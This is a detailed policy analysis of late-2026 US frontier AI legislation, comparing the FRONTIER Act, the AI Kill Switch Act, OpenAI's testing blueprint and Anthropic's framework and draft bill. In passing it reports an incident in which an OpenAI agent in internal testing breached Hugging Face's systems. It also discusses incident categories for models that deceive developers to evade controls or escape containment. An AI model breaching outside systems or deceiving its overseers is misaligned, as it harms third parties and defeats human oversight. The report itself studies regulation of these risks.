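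ARI still objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That slightly overstates the problem, because the bill would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident. But that channel does not cover other violations, and the bill offers no protection against retaliation. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, which had not had a committee vote by late November.

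### Where the developers stand on the bill

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* quotes nine organisations, none of them a frontier developer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that wants a single national standard, is also missing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. Their absence is weak evidence of opposition, since a company might like most of a bill and keep quiet while it bargains over the rest.

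There are some indirect signs that the leading developers could accept much of the FRONTIER Act. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's publication that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, said that Anthropic and OpenAI helped to shape the New York and Illinois laws, so a federal law modelled on them would meet less resistance from the industry. But those laws have nothing like the benefit-risk test, the FRONTIER Act's most demanding provision, so the companies' support for them is little evidence of how they view that test. According to ARI, all three leading developers have published their own blueprints for federal legislation.

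### Rival bills

The most serious competitor was a Senate bill that was never introduced. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September reworking a 2023 bill. Reuters reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that their proposal would have given developers a "duty of care" to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that negotiators were discussing a power to block releases, which companies could challenge in federal court.

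The senators also considered letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test its products. Such a duty could catch a developer that leaves out a cheap safeguard, however useful its model is. But Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and much of the duty's effect would depend on that definition.

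*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later they were disagreeing about how far to go, and by 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20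 million a day.

Lieu and Moran acted two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but their bill might not have applied to that breach. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

Other proposals are narrower. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors, and would let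 federal evaluators request developers' internal figures.

Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed much stricter regulation. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to get one. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligence.

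### The elections and the closing session

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice of congressional candidate.

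That figure is a poor measure of support for a frontier AI law. The question combined AI with data centers, so a voter worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as one worried about bioweapons. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, which suggests local concerns explain much of the result. A voter who wanted less regulation could also call AI a major factor.

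The results have already changed the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in force and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would fill the gap that Fathom identified. It would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build more capable successors. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not signed on.

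Kern pointed out that Democrats now have less reason to accept concessions they negotiated while in the minority. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Party leaders also have to decide which committee will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has not ruled out a special committee, but some future committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

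Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, and Lieu wanted to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session closed. But in November the strongest bipartisan push on AI was for limits on chip exports to China, which lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defence bill.

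Trump is the largest obstacle to a bill in the new Congress. In September, he said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as an indication that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members and Moran as one of its chairs, may help find some of them. Supporters could also attach safety rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to refuse, as lawmakers are trying to do with chip exports.

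## OpenAI's proposal: mandatory testing without a power to block release

OpenAI wants Congress to require government testing of the most capable models before release, but does not want the testers to be able to stop a release. The company set out this position in a blueprint for federal legislation in June 2026 and added to it in an essay that September. It had asked for much stricter rules in 2023 and much lighter ones in 2025.

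### How the company's position changed

At the May 2023 Senate hearing, Altman said he would create an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability and take licences away from developers that broke safety standards. That agency would have had strong power to block releases.

A year later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required catastrophic risk assessments and the ability to shut a model down (Jolyen 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). In an August 2024 letter to the bill's author, the company argued that the federal government should set such rules, rather than a patchwork of states. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*.

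In March 2025, in its advice to the Trump administration on an AI action plan, OpenAI proposed that developers work with federal officials voluntarily, rather than under binding rules, and get relief from state AI laws. That August, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI or had signed the EU's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had already committed to both, so the change would have added little to its obligations.

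By May 2026 the industry's campaign for a federal ban on state AI laws had stalled, and OpenAI was endorsing state laws instead. In June OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory testing. On 29 July Altman told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, though he had not discussed particular bills with lawmakers, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, published an essay calling for mandatory national rules.

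Lehane gives two explanations for these changes. In his September essay, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he says that OpenAI reconsidered some state bills because of a recent jump in what its models can do. In May he had told Politico that California and New York were going to regulate anyway, and that the only question was what kind of rules they would write. Both explanations could be true, but the second implies that OpenAI's support depends partly on the alternatives, so it might weaken if a federal law removed the threat of stricter state laws.

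### The date of the blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on frontier models. OpenAI announced the paper the next day in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), where it described the order as "an important step forward".

The order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. OpenAI's proposal goes further by making testing mandatory, but it stops short of preclearance because the test would result only in advice. If the White House wanted to make its own scheme compulsory, it could adopt this part of the blueprint without giving any official a veto over releases.

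### What developers would have to do

Developers would have to test their most capable models for severe risks: loss of control, misalignment, progress towards recursive self-improvement, and help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They would then add safeguards and explain why any remaining risks were "appropriately managed". OpenAI does not propose a standard for judging that explanation, whereas the FRONTIER Act compares benefits with catastrophic risk, although that standard has problems.

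Developers would also publish a safety framework and transparency reports on how they test models and decide whether to deploy them, but could redact trade secrets and security details. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the blueprint does not require them to give the government an unredacted copy, so nobody outside the company could easily tell whether a redaction was justified.

Each year, large developers would hire an independent auditor to check whether they had met these requirements and followed their own frameworks. They would have to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff. The proposal would also protect employees who reported severe risks or violations of the law from retaliation, which the FRONTIER Act does not do.

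Companies would report critical safety incidents involving *deployed* models, and any unauthorised access to sensitive weights. This wording would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI disclosed seven weeks later, because the model involved was unreleased. Such a gap matters more as developers give their models more work before release.

### Testing by CAISI

The blueprint's main new idea is a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before public release. This would start only when CAISI had the experts and equipment to do it properly. To build that capacity, OpenAI wants Congress to establish CAISI permanently, fund it, give it access to classified computers, let it hire quickly at competitive salaries, and have its director report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior cabinet official.

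CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the finished product would be. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to make them. The developer would then have to publish the findings and its response. Updated versions would need a new evaluation only if they crossed a set threshold.

Suppose CAISI found that a model gave novices useful help in making a nerve agent, and recommended a stronger filter. The developer could release the model without the stronger filter as long as it published the finding and its reasons for disagreeing. Few companies would want to publish that, so the duty to disclose might often be enough. The duty would work less well if the finding were ambiguous, or if a rival were about to release a similar model.

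The evaluation would also have a deadline. If CAISI missed it because of staff shortages, hardware shortages or "other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. The proposal makes no exception for delays caused by the developer, so a company might cause CAISI to miss the deadline by answering its questions slowly. Congress could easily fix this by pausing the countdown while CAISI waited for an answer.

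A rule that lets developers release a model if the government misses its deadline can be combined with much stronger government powers. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but a developer could still go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. OpenAI's proposal also allows release after a missed deadline, but gives officials no power to block it.

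OpenAI proposes separate technical assessments at regular intervals, because tests before public release would not show the government what a model was doing inside the company that built it. Organisations certified by CAISI would assess highly capable models in internal use, the security of models, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI thinks may become the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade. They would report to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether to add safeguards.

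### Liability and the wider programme

OpenAI wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that break the rules, but gives no figures for penalties. It also says that liability law should keep developers accountable for severe harms and should not give them a "blanket" safe harbour, meaning general immunity from lawsuits in return for compliance. That wording would still allow narrower protection. For example, a law could make a clean audit a defence against some claims but not others.

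The rest of the blueprint concerns society's ability to cope with powerful AI. OpenAI asks for tighter export controls on chips, more investment in defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and legal certainty for developers that share safety information with each other. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models on government systems unless the models had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That ban would give developers that want government contracts a commercial reason to cooperate with testers.

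### Reverse federalism

OpenAI wants states to write similar laws first and Congress to adopt them later, a plan it calls "reverse federalism." *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, a July essay by Lehane (2026), gives the fullest account. California required developers to disclose their safety practices, New York showed that a second state could adopt the same approach, and Illinois added independent audits. If enough large states copied these laws, developers would in practice face a single national standard, which Congress could then enact.

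Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's work on data privacy. The industry's lobbyists persuaded many state legislatures to pass nearly identical privacy laws while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways, particularly because people could not sue over violations. Lehane replied that OpenAI is asking for relatively strong rules this time because it wants to reverse growing public opposition to AI.

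As the last step, OpenAI (2026) supports preempting state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. States could still legislate on other subjects, such as child protection and the environmental effects of data centers.

OpenAI calls the states "laboratories of democracy", which are useful because they can try different rules. In July, however, Lehane asked states to keep to the common elements and warned them against "mission creep" into national security or highly technical reviews. If states follow this advice, their laws will agree with each other but provide little evidence about which rules work best.

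OpenAI is also partly responsible for the agreement among the states. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Politico that the company had worked to weaken California's SB 53 and had watered down New York's law by pressing the governor to align it with California's. A spokesperson for California Governor Gavin Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions. Even if OpenAI's influence was modest, the similarity of these laws is weak evidence that legislators independently reached the same view, so Congress would do better to judge each provision on its merits.

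### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI argues that democratic governments should decide how to manage frontier risks, and that no single company should decide how fast AI develops. This seems at odds with its proposal to let developers decide whether to release each model. OpenAI appears to reason that governments need information first. CAISI would collect it, and elected officials could add further powers if the findings justified them. OpenAI says CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as the risks become clearer.

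OpenAI also thinks that CAISI needs to build up its expertise first, because a new institution with a veto and too few experts could delay every important model, including those that defenders need. In Lehane's July account, federal testing is partly meant to get capable models to government, infrastructure operators and allies faster. OpenAI prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper", and it wants to keep releasing models in stages to learn from how people use them.

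Altman took the same case to Washington the week the blueprint came out. He planned to argue against requiring government approval before a model's release and to ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

OpenAI wants Congress rather than the states to take the lead because only the federal government has classified intelligence and specialists in weapons of mass destruction. This argument is strong for bioweapon and cyberattack testing but much weaker for disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection, which do not need classified information and which states already require in various forms.

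In his September essay, Lehane argues that the rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and not to startups, small developers or researchers working far from the frontier. He also argues that frontier safety rules should not become a way of regulating open-weight models. Most of these models, he says, compete on cost, control and speed, and they can help defenders who need to run a model on their own machines.

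This is narrower than an exemption for all open-weight models. Lehane wants duties to depend on a model's capability, so an open-weight model at the frontier would presumably be covered, and he expects open models to approach today's frontier. He does not explain how the developer of such a model could comply with rules on monitoring and incidents after release. Once people can run a model on their own computers, the developer cannot see what it does or withdraw it.

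### The reception of the blueprint

The most detailed critique came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (18 June 2026), Fatima Faisal Khan examined what each provision of OpenAI's text would need in order to work.

Khan objects that the key terms have no definitions. The duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all rely on "severe risk", which OpenAI never defines. An engineer who lost their job after reporting a worrying test result might need to convince a court that the result concerned a severe risk, so many would not report. On incident reporting, Khan points to a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

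The blueprint also depends on things that do not yet exist, including agreed ways to measure recursive self-improvement and a supply of qualified assessors. Khan questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors for only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, which might be quicker and would avoid having developers pay their own assessors.

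Khan's most practical warning is that overriding state laws too early could leave a period with neither state laws nor a working federal system. Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but building the federal system would take years. The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit duties, for example, would not start until a year after enactment. OpenAI says that preemption should come with a federal framework "in place", but that could mean either enacted or operating.

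Khan argues that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. With the $100 million a year proposed in the Great American AI Act draft, she thinks CAISI could manage the computing costs but would struggle to match the salaries developers pay. If several companies finished models at once and CAISI fell behind, they could release the models untested. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of granting automatic permission to release. She accepts that publicity before release and liability afterwards would be adequate for most risks, but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo one.

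Some of this criticism is about missing detail that a statute would need but a policy paper does not. OpenAI said it was offering principles and expected others to work out the details, and Congress would have to define "severe risk" whoever proposed the law. The objections to automatic release and early preemption are stronger, because they concern policy choices that drafting alone would not settle.

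The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more welcoming. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he called the blueprint "a highly reasonable document" that exceeded his expectations. He was less worried by the lack of a power to block release. He argued that if a test result were alarming enough, national security officials would act with or without specific authority, and the main developers would cooperate. The export controls on Anthropic's models that same month give his prediction some support.

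Mowshowitz's own doubts were mostly about the bargain with the states. He worried that fines of a million dollars would mean little to companies of this size, that a federal agency might enforce the law selectively or not at all, and that Congress might never return to the subject after preempting the states. He reports that Calvin also liked much of the blueprint but was very wary of preemption. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the testing proposal was reasonable because a civilian agency working mostly in the open was less likely than the classified process in Trump's order to turn tests into a licensing system.

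Calvin's view carries some weight because OpenAI had subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on California's law, which gave him little reason to be generous. In May he told Politico that the company's support for audits in Illinois had pleasantly surprised him, since he had expected it to lobby for a version without them. He thought OpenAI's approach in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" after an earlier one that had been reactive and haphazard.

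### What the September essay answered

The clearest improvement in Lehane's essay is a proposed rule for incidents during testing. Companies would have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models bypass during development or evaluation, if the models materially access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information. This would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. But the notice would go to the victim, and OpenAI was still working out which other incidents companies should report to the federal government. Lehane also wants the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and to show that their safeguards work.

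The essay partly answers Khan's question about where auditors would come from. OpenAI endorsed four California bills, two of which deal with this directly. SB 813 covers the designation of organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 covers the registration and independence of AI auditors. The other two concern children's use of chatbots and screening synthetic DNA orders. On SB 813, Lehane says that OpenAI would still prefer a federal system but that California can help build one in the meantime. He is more positive here about what states can do than he was in July, when he warned about technical reviews.

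These endorsements came after all four bills had passed the legislature and a day after Newsom had signed two of them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* identifies SB 813 and AB 1405 as newly enacted. OpenAI's support can have done little to pass those two, but it would make it harder for the company to argue against similar rules elsewhere.

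The essay does not settle the main disputes about the blueprint. Lehane calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but does not propose giving any official the power to enforce them against an unwilling developer. He promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work that it cannot make sufficiently safe. The Next Web lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among his requests to Congress, but the essay describes them as tests OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra. CAISI's missed deadlines, the meaning of "severe risk" and the timing of preemption remain unresolved, as they were in June.

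### The rules that OpenAI can live with

Politico described OpenAI's state campaign as a push for safety laws "that the industry can live with", and the company's proposal to Congress has met the same suspicion. The Next Web objects that a well-resourced developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the law would mainly burden smaller rivals. That is broadly true of current practice, but a law could still be useful because it would prevent the leading company from later dropping the practice to save time. And if the duties applied only to a handful of large laboratories, most smaller rivals would be exempt.

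*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks led by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself. This support gave OpenAI's critics another argument, but it is not clear evidence that the company prefers weak rules, because the senators were also discussing a power to block releases. Critics also point to a $25 million donation by Brockman and his wife to a group that opposes restrictive AI rules, which OpenAI says was personal, according to *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (Reuters, 2026).

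The best evidence against the charge came in the middle of that month, when Lehane told reporters that OpenAI could support the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and that he had told one of the bill's sponsors the same, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026). OpenAI had never before backed a federal mandate for outsiders to assess developers' work, though it endorsed only parts of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An IVO's review would go further than the compliance audit in the blueprint, but an IVO could not stop a release either.

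OpenAI may since have moved further. According to Jolyen's summary, Lehane called for "mechanisms to restrict or shut down potentially dangerous AI systems" in an essay published the day after the midterm elections. That could mean a government power to block a model, which the company rejected in June, or a duty on developers to build an off switch that only they control.

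## Anthropic's framework, its draft bill and the reaction

In June 2026, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, which proposed giving the government power to stop the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI had rejected such a power the same month. Khan called the framework a "sharply different answer" to the question of whether an evaluator's findings could block a release. Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it privately to a few congressional offices. When Politico published the draft on 16 October, many safety advocates thought it weaker than both the framework and the FRONTIER Act.

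### From transparency to binding rules

Anthropic supported AI safety laws earlier than OpenAI did, though cautiously. In August 2024 it said the benefits of California's revised SB 1047 "likely outweigh" the costs, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill.

A year later, in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, Anthropic (2025) backed California's next bill, which relied mainly on disclosure. It still preferred federal action to a patchwork of state laws, and shortly before SB 53 took effect, it called for a federal transparency standard. It argued that a law stops companies from quietly dropping their safety practices as models improve and competition intensifies.

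Amodei explains this caution with two old problems in regulation. Regulators often lack the knowledge to judge complicated trade-offs, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. A technology's effects are also hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, which is called the Collingridge dilemma. The first problem is a reason to wait, but the second means that waiting can make the effects harder to manage. Disclosure laws were Anthropic's compromise, because the evidence they produced could later help legislators aim heavier rules at the worst risks.

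By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, mainly from Mythos's skill at hacking. But Anthropic learned what Mythos could do by testing its own model, and it wanted the public to know. This is good evidence that a developer's disclosures can change policy, though much weaker evidence that a disclosure law would reveal facts a less willing developer preferred to hide.

Amodei also thinks the June proposals may not be enough for long. If AI systems come to look less like aircraft and more like weaponisable nuclear material, he writes, governments may need more aggressive measures, "perhaps relatively soon". He gives no test for when that point has been reached. Three months later he called for the industry to slow down.

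Anthropic continued to back stricter state laws. It supported the AI safety provisions of a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to consider a requirement like the one in Illinois. But Anthropic had not publicly endorsed any particular bill in Congress by mid-October, according to *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

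### Whom the framework would cover, and for which risks

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would regulate only developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and also pass a size test: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or annual spending on AI research and development above $1 billion.

The framework's compute threshold is the same as the European Union's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. A developer needs to meet only one of the two parts of the size test, so the framework would fully cover a laboratory that spent billions and sold almost nothing, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

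Under Anthropic's framework, a company that trained a very capable model while spending $800 million a year and earning little would have no duties, not even to report an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act places some duties on every developer above its compute threshold. Anthropic suggests that a government agency review the criteria for which developers are covered at least once a year. It also thinks a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

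The duties cover the same four risks as Amodei's June essay: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic chose these because it thinks the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and that frontier models could plausibly cause it soon. Unlike the others, automated research need not hurt anyone directly. The worry is that it could make a model much better at hacking or biology before evaluators had caught up with the previous version.

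The list is narrower than OpenAI's, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects to adjust its own list over time. The second half of the framework covers society's defences against biological and cyber attacks, such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and sturdier infrastructure, which take years to build.

### What developers would publish and report

Each developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework and name the corporate officer mainly responsible for it. The developer would certify its compliance every year and could face penalties for materially misrepresenting the facts. It would also publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and tests, when it released a model for general use that was materially more capable in one of the four areas or had materially weaker safeguards.

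The main addition to existing state law is a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models the developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The report would describe how the models could be misused or go wrong, what the developer had done about those risks, and how much risk remained.

Under Anthropic's standard, the public version of this report should let an outsider reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone with all the developer's information. So a developer could redact the details of a test in which its model helped to design a pathogen, but not so much that readers concluded the biological risk was low. This would prevent some of the selective disclosure that an unqualified right to redact trade secrets allows. Enforcing it would require someone to see both the redacted and unredacted versions, which is one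 of the evaluator's jobs.

Developers would also have to protect their models and training equipment against outside hackers and their own staff, test those defences regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. They would watch for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The framework would create channels for reporting these attacks to the agency and other developers.

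Incident reporting is the part that dated fastest. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. Four kinds of event would count:

- theft of a model's weights, or malicious tampering with them;
- harm that results from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

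The July breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. It would probably have counted only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that met the last condition, so the framework might well have allowed OpenAI not to disclose it.

### The evaluator's published review

Within six months of a law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models and be able to question the company. It would then publish a review of the report.

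The evaluator would assess whether the report gave enough information, its reasoning was rigorous and its redactions were appropriate. It would also have to say whether it disagreed with any key claims, especially about the level of risk in each of the four areas. It could publish its concerns, including any about how the developer had treated it, as long as it did not reveal confidential information.

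This is a bigger job than the annual compliance audit in OpenAI's blueprint, and more public than the audits under the White House accord. A developer that believed its model was safe would have to argue this knowing that a well-informed outsider might publicly contradict it.

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no mature market of evaluators and that developers might choose the least demanding one, which it calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government publish standards, explore a licensing system and help evaluators find funding that does not come from the developers they examine. Agencies could also rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment looks like the most useful of these ideas, because a developer that cannot choose its evaluator has much less chance to reward a lenient one. A government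 agency might eventually supplement or replace private evaluators.

### A menu of ways to stop a model

Anthropic proposes some enforcement provisions that would apply whatever else Congress decided. They would ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about safety compliance, protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and make fines rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. Scaling fines to revenue would address the concern that a million-dollar fine means little to the largest developers.

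Anthropic was less sure how to stop a dangerous model, so it offered a menu. In its main version an agency would look for any of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from its models, even with their safeguards.

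The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

Anthropic also lists options for preventing abuse of this power. Congress could require the agency to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. For an imminent catastrophe, Anthropic suggests fast-tracked lawsuits or temporary restrictions that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Congress could also prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike.

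Limiting the agency to the four violations would make it hard for an official to punish a company out of dislike. Someone outside the agency would first have to find a problem, or the developer would have to break a procedural rule. The limit would also make the agency depend heavily on the evaluator. If intelligence officials learned of a danger the evaluator had missed, the agency could not act on that knowledge alone.

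Anthropic told policymakers that they could combine these options, and start with a lighter approach and revisit it later. This flexibility is reasonable in a policy paper on an unsettled subject, but it meant that a bill with a strong regulator and a bill with a very weak one could both be described as following the framework, which became important in October.

### The draft bill of October 2026

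Anthropic had been advocating the ideas in the draft for months, and members of Congress wanted to see them as a bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a public reply quoted by Mowshowitz. Cimino added that it did not include everything the company would like to see in law.

The draft bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, establish safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically examine each developer. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

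Stopping a model would take several steps. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. There is apparently no deadline for reporting a danger it notices partway through. The department would then have to make its own detailed case and take it to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

The judge could suspend the model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm the order might do to the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety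 first' approach*). No other federal agency or official could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

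| Subject | June framework | October draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, reports on new models, whistleblower protection | Required | Required | Kept |
| Loss of control as a reportable incident | Only if it causes death or injury, or involves certain kinds of deception | Also covers a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems | Strengthened |
| Internal use of a dangerous model | Listed remedies concern deployed models | A court can halt it | Strengthened |
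| Quality of evaluators | Government standards, possibly licensing, ratings and random assignment | Evaluators register and certify themselves | Weakened |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing reports, a poor evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | Only an imminent catastrophe | Weakened |
| Automated research | One of the four main risks | Not a ground for stopping a model, though other provisions address it | Weakened |
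| Who can stop a model | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | Only a court | Narrowed to the more cautious option |
| Later changes by an agency | Yearly review of coverage and a possible role for rulemaking | Almost no rulemaking | Largely dropped |
| State law | Override it only for a federal law as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Override it in three areas, and stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Weakened |

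### How much the changes matter

The June proposal already included the court route among its options, so its appearance in the draft was not a reversal. The larger change is in the evidence a court would need. In June, an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk was itself a violation that could justify a remedy, whereas in the draft it only supports the Commerce Department's case, which the judge would examine afresh.

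The word "imminent" could also limit when the department can act. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can help a competent graduate student make a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. The June framework would probably let the agency act, since the risk is significant. Under the draft, the developer could argue that no attack was imminent. A judge might decide that the risk begins as soon as the model is available, but the department would have to win that argument before it could intervene.

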